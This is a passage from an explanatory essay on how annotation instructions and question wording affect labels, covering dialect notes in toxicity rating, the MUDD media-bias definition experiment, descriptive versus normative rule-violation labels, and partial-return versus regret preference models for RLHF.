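| Tweet and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

For the statistical tests, the researchers counted "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. On the question about anyone, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either note, and both differences were significant. On the question about the rater's own reaction, only the note on race made a significant difference, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

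### Did the note bias raters or inform them?

One explanation is that the notes made raters more lenient. Besides naming a dialect or a race, the instructions told raters that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples of expressions that are harmless in African American English. In the race condition, raters also saw tweets by Black authors that the researchers had already marked as not toxic. A rater could easily conclude that the researchers wanted fewer "yes" answers. Sap and colleagues warn that people's wish not to seem prejudiced may have affected the results.

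The question about whether a tweet could offend anyone gives this explanation some support. Someone who doesn't know the dialect could still be offended even if the rater knows what dialect the tweet is in, yet the notes reduced "yes" answers more on this question than on the one about the rater's own reaction. The support is limited because raters may have taken "anyone" to mean anyone who understands the tweet.

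The other explanation is that raters needed the information to judge the tweets correctly. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. A rater who doesn't know the expression could make the same mistake. The speaker also matters, because some words are insults from outsiders but friendly within the group they were once used to disparage. Raters who see a tweet without its author don't know whose words they are judging. If the note gave them that information, the change in labels came from specification. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a paper on automated moderation, comes close to this view. It interprets the experiment as showing that part of the problem lies in the labelling, not in the tweets.

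The dialect note lowered the share of "yes" answers from 42.5% to 33.1%. It may have corrected misunderstandings that had made the first figure too high, or it may have made raters too lenient, so that the second figure is too low. Both could have happened, with different raters or different tweets. The explanations cannot be distinguished from the labels, because both predict fewer "yes" answers.

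Researchers could tell raters what "his ass" means without mentioning toxicity, to separate the effect of the information from that of the suggested verdict. They could also check whether the note makes raters more tolerant of plain threats in African American English. The dialect doesn't excuse a threat, so greater tolerance would point to leniency.

Even then, someone would have to decide what the labels are for. The author's dialect is relevant if a platform wants to know whether the author was insulting someone. But if the platform wants to predict how many readers a tweet will upset, labels from raters who saw no note on dialect may be more useful, because most readers won't see one either.

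### What raters know about the author

If raters judge African American English harshly because they don't understand it, Black raters should find it less offensive on average, since they are more likely to know it. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found no such difference in a study of 641 people. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because only five of the posts were in the dialect and 13% of the raters were Black. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, raters who were conservative or held traditional values found posts in the dialect more offensive. Attitudes may therefore matter as well as knowledge, and a note on dialect could affect either.

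A project can avoid part of the ambiguity by writing the post author's identity into its definition. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) did this in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* for posts containing slurs against LGBTQ people. Most parts of their definition of "harmful" apply only when the post's author is outside the group the slur refers to. Raters labeled each post twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author did not. The two labels measure different things, so they can differ without contradiction.

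Raters can still disagree when they have relevant information about the author. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities whether they would report posts containing slurs that some members of those communities have reclaimed. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was low in both conditions, at 0.18 when raters assumed that the author belonged to the community and 0.15 when they assumed an outsider. Only 21 people completed the task, and they had no training, so these figures may not hold more widely.

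### Dialect and newer models

Models newer than those Sap and colleagues trained in 2019 still treat the dialect differently. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) used 19 language models as raters, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He gave them 20 pairs of messages with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English, without a note on dialect. Eighteen of the models called the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was about nine percentage points. Because the content was the same, the gap cannot come from harsher statements in one set of messages, as it could with ordinary tweets. Törnberg created the dialect versions by applying a list of known features, so they may not fully match how people write.

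Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American English than on texts in mainstream white English, and often gave the African American English texts lower scores. They note that subjective judgements and unrepresentative groups of raters can bias preference data. A note on dialect could change raters' labels, but it would not make the group of raters more representative.

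## News articles rated under different definitions of media bias

The note on dialect both informed raters and suggested a verdict. In an experiment on news articles from August 2026, researchers independently varied what a definition of bias covers and how fully the definition explains it, two changes to a guideline that often come together. They released the ratings as the Multi-Definition Bias Detection Dataset (MUDD).

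The MUDD researchers did this because media bias datasets, of which an earlier survey covered 115, can use the same category name with different definitions. A model trained on one of these datasets may then have learned to detect something other than what the name suggests.

### Three concepts, each with a short and a long definition

The researchers chose four categories of bias and took three concepts for each from existing research.

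| Category | First concept | Second concept | Third concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic bias | Loaded word choice | Grammar that obscures or stresses who is responsible | Demeaning or stigmatizing labels for people |
| Gender bias | One gender appears more often, for example as experts | Gender stereotypes in how the article describes people | Irrelevant attention to looks or family |
| Political bias | Praise and criticism that favour one side | More coverage of one side's problems | Framing that pushes one reading of the facts |
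| Context bias | Missing facts that readers need | More space and better arguments for one side | Unnecessary details that stir emotion |

They then wrote two definitions of every concept, 24 in all. Each short definition had one or two sentences and one example. For loaded word choice, the example contrasted "Police dispersed the crowd after midnight" with "Police crushed a mob after midnight." Each long definition repeated the short one and added some explanation and two more examples.

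The 354 participants, recruited online in the United States, each read six of 300 news articles. In each category they saw only one of the six definitions, and they rated each article from 1 (strongly disagree that it was biased) to 6 (strongly agree). This between-subjects design compares people who read different definitions, so participants could not try to keep their answers consistent across definitions or guess which difference the researchers hoped to find. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting the data.

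Four language models did the same task. Each rated all 300 articles under all 24 definitions, which gave 28,800 ratings to compare with 8,496 from people.

### Why vary the length of a definition?

The researchers varied the length of the definitions as well as the concept defined, so they could compare the effect of changing the concept with the effect of explaining it at greater length. An experiment with only two wordings does not allow this comparison. If the long and short definitions of a concept have the same meaning, any difference between the ratings made under them must come from the extra text.

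If ratings change much more with the concept than with the length of its definition, the amount of explanation can't be the main reason for the change. But definitions of equal length can differ in other ways that affect raters. The example for demeaning labels describes a neighbourhood "being overrun by junkies", while the example for grammar is "Disability benefits were cut by 8%." After reading about "junkies", a person may find an ordinary news article mild by comparison. We can learn little about this effect by comparing the short and long definitions of demeaning labels, because the long one adds more examples of the same sort.

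The researchers chose examples and phrasing that differed between concepts as much as they could justify. This made the concepts easier to tell apart, but it also meant that the wording differed more between concepts than between lengths. They acknowledge that each definition is only one defensible way to express its concept. With several independently written definitions per concept, they could have estimated how much the wording matters.

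### How much the ratings changed

The average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 under a definition about word choice, 3.40 under one about grammar and 2.97 under one about demeaning labels. The highest and lowest averages differ by 0.80 points, though the researchers elsewhere give the largest gap as 0.84.

For each category, the table shows the largest difference between two concepts as Cohen's *d*, the number of standard deviations between their average ratings. The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread.

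| Category | People | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic bias | 0.56 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.68 |
| Gender bias | 0.25 | 1.09 | 1.33 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Political bias | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Context bias | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.85 |

The concept had a statistically significant effect on people's ratings in all four categories. Length had a significant effect only for linguistic bias, and that effect was far smaller than the concept's. Length may still have had an effect in the other three categories that wasn't statistically significant, and the concept's effect was small for political and context bias. The contrast between concept and length is therefore most convincing for linguistic bias.

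The models' ratings changed more than people's in every category, except for Llama's on gender bias. Llama gave nearly every article the lowest rating for gender bias, with averages between 1.04 and 1.10 for all three concepts, so its ratings could hardly go lower. A model can have a larger *d* just because its ratings are less spread out, but the models' averages also moved further than people's. For gender bias, the largest gap between averages was about 2.4 to 2.8 times as large for GPT-4o and Claude as for people.

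The researchers suggest that people bring a broad, everyday idea of bias to the task and partly apply it whichever definition they are given, while models follow the definition more literally. That would explain why changing the definition affects models' ratings more than people's. A project therefore can't use a model's sensitivity to a definition to estimate how people will respond to it.

Definition length had less consistent effects on the models. It had no significant effect on Claude's ratings and small effects of 0.12 on GPT-4o's ratings of gender and context bias. On context bias, Llama gave higher ratings with the short definitions and Qwen with the long ones, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. For Llama, this difference was more than half as large as the effect of the concept.

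Random variation between runs does not explain GPT-4o's sensitivity to concepts. The researchers had it rate 60 of the articles five times under every definition, with a setting that makes its answers vary. In three categories, the largest gap between concepts was at least 3.5 times the typical spread of repeated ratings, but for context bias it was only 1.3 times that spread. They did not repeat this check with the other models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the Llama and Qwen models were small, so newer or larger models may respond differently.

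### Whether a longer definition keeps the same target

For linguistic bias, the effect of definition length on people's ratings also depended on the concept. If longer definitions only made people more careful or more lenient, ratings for word choice, grammar and labels would probably have changed by about the same amount. The uneven change suggests that some of the added explanations affected what people looked for.

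The definitions make this plausible. The long definition of loaded word choice adds that many small choices can add up and slowly tilt an article's tone. Someone who has read only the short definition may look for a phrase as strong as "crushed a mob" and find none, but with the long definition they might reasonably count the same article. The long definition of demeaning labels "also covers" labels that reduce a person to one negative trait. The short definition already mentions "stigmatizing" labels, so it is debatable whether this extends the concept or spells out what it already included.

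A longer definition can also make a concept easier to apply. The short definition of selective political coverage is about repeatedly highlighting one side's scandals, which a single article can hardly show. The long definition explains how to recognize selective coverage within one article. However, length had no significant effect on people's ratings of political bias, so a difference in wording need not change the labels.

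The researchers conclude that lengthening a definition brings diminishing returns once the concept is fixed. But they left borderline cases and counterexamples out of the long definitions because these might have changed how people interpreted the concept. Working guidelines are often lengthened to cover such cases. The official definition of a half bathroom made a large difference only for the room with one fixture. Instructions for rating doubtful articles could have a similarly large effect, which MUDD doesn't test.

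### Different targets or a moved threshold?

The researchers argue that people who define the same category of bias differently measure different things. The best evidence is in the definitions themselves. An article reporting that benefits "were cut" without saying who cut them fits the definition about grammar, but it may not fit the one about demeaning labels. A consistent rater can therefore rate the same article high under one definition and low under the other.

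The researchers chose concepts that could vary independently within an article, but some of them overlap. The definition of loaded word choice includes labels, so an article that calls people "junkies" fits both that definition and the one for demeaning labels. Because loaded word choice also covers other kinds of wording, a consistent rater should usually find at least as much bias under that definition. The average ratings were 3.77 for loaded word choice and 2.97 for demeaning labels, as one would expect if raters followed the definitions.

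However, the same averages could arise if participants ignored most of the definition they were given. They might all have judged how slanted an article seemed overall, while harsh examples such as "junkies" led those who read them to require more slant before agreeing that it was biased. The average rating would then be lower with the definition about demeaning labels, even though all participants judged the same property.

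Ranking the articles by score would help separate these explanations, because a moved threshold would not reverse the ranking. If one article repeatedly hides who made a decision and another calls people "junkies", raters who follow the definitions should score the first article higher under the definition about grammar and the second higher under the definition about labels.

Researchers could test this by correlating the articles' average ratings under two concepts and correcting for unreliability, as was necessary in Holleman's experiments on "forbid" and "allow". MUDD has too few human ratings per article for a precise answer. Its 354 participants read six articles each, giving 2,124 readings, or about seven per article. Because these are divided among three concepts, each article has about 2.4 readers per concept.

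People who had read the same definition often disagreed as well. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39 overall and ranged from 0.11 to 0.56 across the categories, with the highest value for political bias. The researchers could calculate agreement only on the 15% of the data where several people had rated the same article under the same definition. If alpha roughly represents the reliability of one person's rating, the reliability of an average of *k* ratings is approximately

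*R = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)*.

With 2.4 ratings per article, this gives a reliability of about 0.23 where alpha is 0.11 and about 0.75 where it is 0.56. In the worst case, ratings for two concepts that ranked the articles identically would be expected to correlate at only 0.23. With 300 articles, the margin of error would be about 0.11 in either direction. Dividing by 0.23 to correct for unreliability would increase the margin to roughly 0.5, too wide to tell whether the ratings measure one concept or two related ones.

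The models' ratings suit this test better because each model rated every article under every definition. Anyone with the released data can correlate a model's 300 ratings under one definition with its ratings under another. A low correlation would show that the model ranked the articles differently under the two definitions, though people might not have done the same.

Two of the study's findings about individual articles could reflect re-ranking, but neither clearly shows it. Ratings of the same article differed by up to 5 points between definitions, the full width of the scale. That is much larger than the change in the averages, but it is the most extreme of a great many comparisons. Ratings also changed more for articles with middling ratings than for clear-cut ones in every category except context bias. A shift in the threshold for bias would have the same effect, because it would change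 judgments of borderline articles but not obvious ones.

Similar averages can also be misleading. If one definition raised the ratings of some articles and lowered those of others, the changes could cancel out in the average even though the definitions had different targets. The researchers may still be right to interpret the small effect of the concept on political bias, together with the relatively high agreement, as a sign that people share a stable idea of this kind of bias.

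### Applying a definition or giving an opinion

The rating question may have weakened the definitions' influence on participants. It began with "In my opinion", although participants were supposed to apply a definition the researchers had given them. A participant who considers the passive voice harmless could recognize that an article fits the definition about grammar and still disagree that it is biased. Another might apply the definition regardless of her own view. If participants differed in this way, agreement would be lower and the differences between definitions would probably be smaller.

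The researchers checked whether participants' politics or attitudes to gender affected their ratings. After accounting for the assigned definitions, they found that any effects were statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of 0.10. This makes political prejudice an unlikely explanation for the results, but it doesn't rule out differences in what people count as bias, since two people with the same politics can disagree about whether the passive voice hides responsibility.

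An agreement scale can also mix how biased an article is with how certain the rater is, since someone may strongly agree that an article is slightly biased. More confident raters gave more extreme ratings (correlations between 0.42 and 0.45) but did not agree with one another more.

Low agreement is common in this field, even with other rating questions. In *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection*, Gipp, Krieger and colleagues (2021) reported an alpha of 0.144 for online workers who labelled biased language and 0.419 for experts. These figures come from different material and a different task, so they don't show how much the words "In my opinion" contributed to disagreement in MUDD.

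### A hundred ways to word the same request

In *GPT as a measurement tool*, a study with language models, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) rewrote a definition in widely different styles, whereas the MUDD researchers compared only short and long definitions. The paper's software, GABRIEL, has OpenAI's GPT models rate texts from 0 to 100 on attributes such as "populist" or "isolationist". Asirvatham works at OpenAI, and Mokski worked there during the study.

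The researchers wrote 100 versions of the software's instructions for rating 300 excerpts from State of the Union speeches on the same characteristics. One version was 32 words long, one used 563 words of archaic English, and one was full of internet slang. The average correlation with ratings from the standard instructions ranged from 0.76 for "isolationist" to 0.98 for a focus on foreign policy.

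In a separate test, they wrote 100 definitions of each of ten attributes and compared the resulting ratings with ratings made without any definition. The average correlation was between 0.81 and 0.99 for nine of the attributes. For anger towards the other party, it was 0.64, perhaps because few excerpts expressed such anger.

These results suggest that rewording left the order of the speeches mostly intact. But the correlation would be the same if a wording raised every rating by ten points, so some framing bias could remain undetected. MUDD's averages, by contrast, show an overall shift but not whether the order changed. Asirvatham and colleagues also restrict their claim to well-formed prompts with the same meaning, and acknowledge that a leading prompt could bias a model as it could a person.

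They then deliberately changed the meaning of the attributes. They generated 3,000 tweets, one third about clean energy, one third about plants and landscapes, and one third about wildlife. The model rated how "pro environment" and "pro nature" each tweet was, either without a definition or with one that restricted the attribute to a single subject. The table gives the average ratings.

| Attribute and definition | Clean energy | Plants and landscapes | Wildlife |
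|---|---|---|---|
| Pro environment, no definition | 93.0 | 49.8 | 85.4 |
| Pro environment, clean energy only | 93.3 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Pro nature, no definition | 78.0 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| Pro nature, plants and landscapes only | 10.7 | 86.4 | 31.2 |

Wildlife tweets scored slightly higher than tweets about plants when "pro nature" was left undefined, but 55 points lower under the restricted definition. This is specification, a change in what is measured, because a stricter threshold for one general attribute could hardly have separated two groups that started almost level. The test was easy because each tweet had a single subject and each restricted definition limited the model to one subject. News articles are harder because a single article can contain loaded words, wording that hides who is responsible, and demeaning labels.

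The 100 versions of the instructions varied in style, but in *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) point out that none changed how the model was supposed to reach its decision. The researchers tested such a change on about 10,000 surveys of people who had attended baseball games. GPT-4.1 read each fan's comments and predicted the fan's 0-to-10 score for the experience. A revised prompt told it to prioritize any explicit overall verdict, then weigh good points against bad ones, and not to penalize minor complaints too heavily if the tone was positive. The share of predictions within one point of the fan's score rose from 67% to 69%.

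The improvement was small, but Hong and colleagues could verify it because they had the fans' scores. Under both prompts, the model's task was to predict those scores, and the original prompt had led it to give complaints too much weight. MUDD has no comparable record of how biased each article really was.

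## Rule violations: asking for the facts or for the verdict

The MUDD definitions told raters to look for different things, whereas *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) kept the features the same and varied the question. Some raters reported whether a photo or comment had certain features, while others decided whether it broke a rule against those features. Raters who judged the rule directly found fewer violations, even though the verdict seems to follow from the features.

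### Four rules and three sets of instructions

The researchers invented four rules based on real dress codes, school meal policies, pet rules and forum guidelines. Each rule lists three features, and an item breaks the rule if it has any one of them.

| Setting | Forbidden features | Context that some raters received |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes in an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Clothes that "could be worn in an office or school setting" |
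| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | "Healthy and wholesome" meals |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; an aggressive appearance | Dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces" |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, gender, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | "Respectful" comments |

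For each setting, the researchers took 2,000 photos or comments from existing datasets, choosing items that could arguably have at least one of the features. They recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Twenty people labelled each item under each of three sets of instructions, and nobody used more than one set for the same setting.

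- One set began "We would like you to identify some attributes of" the items. Raters answered yes or no for each of the three features and did not see the rule. If they said yes to any feature, the researchers counted this as a violation. The paper calls these labels descriptive.
- Another set introduced the rule and asked whether the item violated it, yes or no. Raters then answered yes or no for each feature, as reasons for their verdict. The paper calls these labels normative.
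- The remaining set asked only about the features but added the context in the table's last column.

In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) news article *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, Zewe (2023) illustrates the difference with two questions about a forum post: "does this text contain obscene language?" and "does this text violate the platform's explicit language policy?"

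### How the labels differed

For each item, the researchers calculated the percentage of raters whose answers amounted to a violation. This percentage differed between the feature labels and the verdicts by an average of about 10 points for clothes and comments and 20 points for meals and dogs. These averages ignore direction, so an item with more violations under one set of instructions does not cancel out an item with fewer.

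The feature labels usually produced more violations than the verdicts. The average difference was less than 8 points for clothes and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Zewe gives a range from 8% for the dress code to 20% for the dogs and describes both figures as absolute differences, but the 8% is closer to the paper's average signed difference.

The researchers also tested each item separately. The feature labels and verdicts differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. At the threshold they used, chance alone could produce significant differences for up to about 5% of items, so the evidence for comments comes from the average over all 2,000. Significant differences were usually more common among contested items, which had at least 20% disagreement in the feature labels. They occurred in 63% of contested meals.

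Part of the gap could come from combining three answers into one verdict. Suppose a rater mistakenly says yes to an absent feature 5% of the time. If an item has none of the three features, the chance of at least one mistaken yes is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, whereas a single question about the rule allows only one mistake. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because raters who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

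The difference also appeared in models trained on the labels. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on the images and ALBERT on the comments, both small by current standards, and tested how well they predicted verdicts on new items. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate than models trained on verdicts and wrongly reported more violations. The average loss of accuracy was comparable to the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or removing 50% to 95% of the data. These tests treated verdicts as the correct answers, so the results show that the choice of training labels matters, but they cannot show that the verdicts were right.

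### Does a violation follow from the features?

The case for calling the gap framing bias is a short argument:

1. The pet rule forbids any dog that appears aggressive.
2. This dog appears aggressive.
3. Therefore, this dog breaks the rule.

Someone who accepts the first two statements cannot consistently reject the third. For a rater who knows the rule, asking about the features would then be equivalent to asking about a violation. This is why Balagopalan and colleagues call their result surprising. They had also avoided features that would require raters to guess someone's intentions or have specialist knowledge.

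The argument assumes that the listed features are all that matters to the verdict, and that "aggressive" means the same in the rule as in a plain description. There are reasons to doubt both assumptions.

People often look beyond the text of a rule when judging whether someone broke it. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) reports an experiment with four rules, one of which bans dogs from a restaurant to prevent noisy interruptions. A blind customer who brings a well-trained guide dog breaks the text of the rule but does not defeat its purpose, while a customer with a naughty pet monkey does the reverse. Across the four rules, both text and purpose affected whether the 115 participants thought someone had broken the rule. A person can therefore know there is a dog in the restaurant and still be unsure whether the rule was broken.

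Excuses can affect verdicts too. Turri and Blouw (2015), in *Excuse Validation*, told people about drivers, bakers and others who broke a rule because something misled them. One driver's faulty speedometer showed 55 miles per hour, the speed limit, when she was going 60. Only 56% of participants said the person in their story had broken the rules. In a version that first checked whether participants understood the facts, about half denied that the behaviour was in any sense incorrect.

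Even if purpose and excuses play no part, the rule may call for a stricter reading of a vague word. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that raters weigh their mistakes differently when they give a verdict, because a wrong verdict could harm someone. A little decision theory shows how this would work. Let *p* be the probability, in the rater's mind, that the dog is aggressive. Let *C₁* be the cost of wrongly reporting an aggressive dog and *C₂* the cost of missing one. The expected cost of saying yes is (1 − *p*)*C₁*, and the expected cost of saying no is *pC₂*. Saying yes is better if

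*p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)*.

If both mistakes are equally bad, she should say yes whenever *p* is above 0.5. If wrongly banning a dog is three times as bad as wrongly admitting one, she should say yes only above 0.75. A rater who is 60% sure that a dog is aggressive can therefore describe it as aggressive and decline to ban it, without changing her mind about the dog.

### What the experiment can tell about the cause

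Raters who judged whether the rule was broken reported most features less often. This fits a stricter reading of words such as "large" and "aggressive" better than it fits exceptions based on purpose or excuses, because a rater who makes an exception would still report that the dog looks aggressive and then say that it may stay. The photos also contained no excuses like a faulty speedometer, so Turri and Blouw's main finding applies to them only indirectly.

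However, raters reported these features as reasons for a verdict they had just given on the same screen. A rater who had answered "no violation" might have said the features were absent to stay consistent. On a subsample, the researchers varied whether the verdict came before or after the features and found no significant difference in the verdicts. This result makes it less likely that raters gave lenient verdicts because they had not yet thought about each feature, but it does not show how they would have reported the features if they had had no verdict to justify.

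A lack of context does not explain the gap well. Adding context made no significant difference to the average feature labels for meals and dogs, even though a dog that looks medium-sized in a photo of a garden might seem large in an apartment. The gap between feature labels and verdicts remained. For comments, context raised the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%. The choice of verb is also an unlikely cause, since asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference in a subsample.

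A general reluctance to say that someone broke a rule is not a good explanation either. In another of Turri and Blouw's experiments, a chess player with no good excuse took 45 seconds over a move when the rules allowed 30, and only 2 of 95 people denied that he had broken the rules. The times in that story were exact, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a dog looks aggressive. Leniency in doubtful cases fits both this result and the larger differences among contested items.

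The wording of the rules might also have led raters to make a broader judgement. The paper calls a meal that breaks its rule "unfit to be served in the school" and a dog that breaks its rule "unsuitable for apartment living". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments* likewise says the question was whether the dogs were fit to be in an apartment. A rater might call a large, placid dog suitable despite its size. Meals and dogs had the largest gaps, but with only four rules this could be a coincidence.

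Balagopalan told Zewe that the team had not explicitly tested why the labels differed. Researchers could test this by telling some raters that any dog they call aggressive will have to leave the building, while still asking them only about features. If their answers matched the verdicts, the consequences would explain the gap. Researchers could also revise the rule so that doubtful cases count as violations. If the gap then disappeared, the original rule had probably left raters to decide how to treat doubtful cases.

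For vague features, the results support specification somewhat more than framing bias. The pet rule does not define "large", and a rater can reasonably require a clearer case to call a dog banned than to call it large. If the rule banned dogs over 20 kilograms and raters knew each dog's weight, the same gap would be much harder to justify. There does not seem to be a direct replication yet. Zewe reports that the team wanted to repeat the study with experts such as doctors or lawyers, who might apply rules more literally than online workers.

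### Labels that suit one use and not another

Balagopalan and colleagues describe the gap as a form of measurement error in systems that automate people's judgements. If such a system is supposed to give the verdict people would give, the verdict labels are arguably the correct ones. A model trained on feature labels would then misjudge cases even if every rater had described every dog carefully, which is specification error in the total survey error framework.

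The validity of the labels depends partly on what they are used for. If an animal shelter wants to know how many of its dogs look aggressive to visitors, the feature labels are suitable and the verdicts would give too low a number. If a building manager wants a system to decide as residents would, the verdicts are more suitable. For this reason, the researchers recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset disclose the labelling questions and state which uses the labels suit.

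Some projects collect feature labels on purpose. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built training and test data for systems that must apply different content policies to the same image. For example, a policy for medical education may allow nudity that a policy for families forbids. Three AI models label facts about each image, such as whether it shows a medical context, and the majority answer becomes the label. A fixed rule for each policy then computes the verdict. When a policy changes, the developers can rewrite its rule and keep the labels if they cover the facts the new rule depends on, whereas verdicts from raters who had read the old policy would be of little use.

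Song and colleagues also had people judge images without seeing the computed verdicts. These people agreed with the verdicts 88% of the time in one part of the test set and 90% in the other. The disagreements may come from human mistakes, errors in the facts, or people applying the policy differently from the fixed rule. The percentages alone don't show which, and the gap that Balagopalan and colleagues found is a reason to check the direction of the disagreements.

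A project can also record both kinds of label. According to *IPS* (2024), a paper on moderating short videos, companies typically turn their policies into decision trees so that trained reviewers judge complex cases consistently. The reviewers' answers at each step of the tree are kept as labels, along with the final one. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), which covers posts that combine images and text, also records which rules apply to a post separately from the final decision. With both records, a project can tell whether two reviewers disagree about what a post contains or about what decision should follow.

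### When leniency is inconsistent or unfair

A lenient verdict can still be a bad one when verdicts are treated as a separate target. Turri and Blouw found that people often denied that someone "broke the rules" but also said that the person "unintentionally broke the rules". These answers contradict each other, because anyone who breaks a rule unintentionally still breaks it. Turri's (2019) follow-up, also titled *Excuse Validation*, found the same overall pattern among 329 Americans and Koreans. About half denied a violation, and most accepted an unintentional one. People who deny the violation may only mean that they don't blame the driver. If so, a project should not use their verdicts to determine whether she exceeded the speed limit.

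Irrelevant moral judgements can also influence verdicts. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,473 people. Their verdicts depended on the rule's text, but also on whether they approved of its purpose and whether the person being judged was to blame for something unrelated. People departed from the text more often under time pressure and less often when they had to wait before answering. Online raters who work quickly may therefore give less literal verdicts than careful ones. A landlord could accept raters being lenient about a dog that only might be aggressive, but not leniency that depends on whether they like its owner.

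Balagopalan and colleagues reply that prejudice against protected groups is unlikely to explain their gap, since the gap was largest for meals and dogs. This is a convincing argument about the cause of the gap, but it does not show that verdicts on people's clothes or comments are fair, and a model trained on prejudiced verdicts would learn the prejudice. Using feature labels instead might not remove the prejudice, because raters can also be prejudiced when they decide whether a comment is threatening or a skirt is short.

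Using language models as raters may not solve the problem either. In tests by Nunes and colleagues, the models' answers also depended on both the text and the purpose of a rule, including for stories written after the models' training data ended. The answers closely tracked people's, so researchers who want strictly literal verdicts cannot assume that a model will give them.

Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting verdicts under conditions that limit bias, instead of copying past decisions or substituting feature labels, though this costs more. Hadfield, one of the researchers behind the experiment, says in *Can AI be better trained?* that developers would have to be careful about how they ask for verdicts and whom they ask. The choice of raters matters because groups may apply the same rule differently, which also raises the question of who is entitled to decide what the rule requires.

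## Comparing routes: "prefer", "better outcomes" and "better decision-making"

The experiment on rules had no answer key because nobody can calculate whether a dog looks aggressive, but a game with fixed points can have one. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026; first released in 2025 and later revised), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people how a vehicle gains and loses points on a map, then asked them to compare short routes. Because the researchers knew the points, they could work out which route each version of the question called for and check whether a new wording moved people's answers towards it.

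The map is a grid of squares. A move subtracts one point on ordinary road and two on brick. A coin adds a point and a roadblock subtracts one. The game ends when the vehicle reaches the destination, which adds 50 points, or hits a sheep, which subtracts 50. Participants learned these rules by driving the vehicle on practice maps. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred a route that ended at a sheep to one that did not.

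In reinforcement learning, a reward function is a rule that assigns points to each step. A developer normally doesn't know people's reward function and tries to infer it from their choices. Here everyone had learned the same reward function, so differences in answers between groups were unlikely to come from different values.

### Two ways to score part of a route

Participants usually saw only three moves of a longer trip. They could judge these moves by the points the vehicle earned or by how well it was driving, and each standard has an exact definition:

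- Partial return is the sum of the rewards during the moves shown.
- Regret is the amount by which the choices shown reduce the total that the vehicle could expect to earn. If every choice was the best available, regret is zero.

When nothing depends on chance, regret is

*regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]*,

where *V* is the largest number of points that the vehicle can still earn from a given position.

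Suppose each move subtracts one point, each coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50. The vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so it can score at most 50 − 5 = 45. On Route A, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects the only two coins nearby, which it can collect only once. On Route B, it makes three moves toward the goal and collects nothing.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
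| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves still needed to reach the goal | 8 | 2 |
| Most points still available | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best possible total | −1 + 42 = 41 | −3 + 48 = 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 41 = 4 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

Route A is better by partial return and route B by regret. To turn such scores into the probability of a choice, researchers use a preference model. Both of the models here use the logistic function, *logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)*, which is 0.5 when two routes have the same score and approaches 1 as the difference grows. Under the partial return model,

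*P(A preferred) = logistic(−1 − (−3)) = logistic(2) ≈ 0.88*.

Under the regret model, a route with less regret is more likely to win, so

*P(B preferred) = logistic(4 − 0) = logistic(4) ≈ 0.98*.

The models disagree because the rater sees only part of each trip. If both routes continued to the goal by the shortest path, A would earn 41 points and B would earn 45, and both models would give B a probability of 0.98.

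### How a wrong assumption changes the learned rewards

An algorithm that learns from preference labels searches for the reward function that makes the raters' choices most probable under an assumed preference model. Most research assumes the partial return model.

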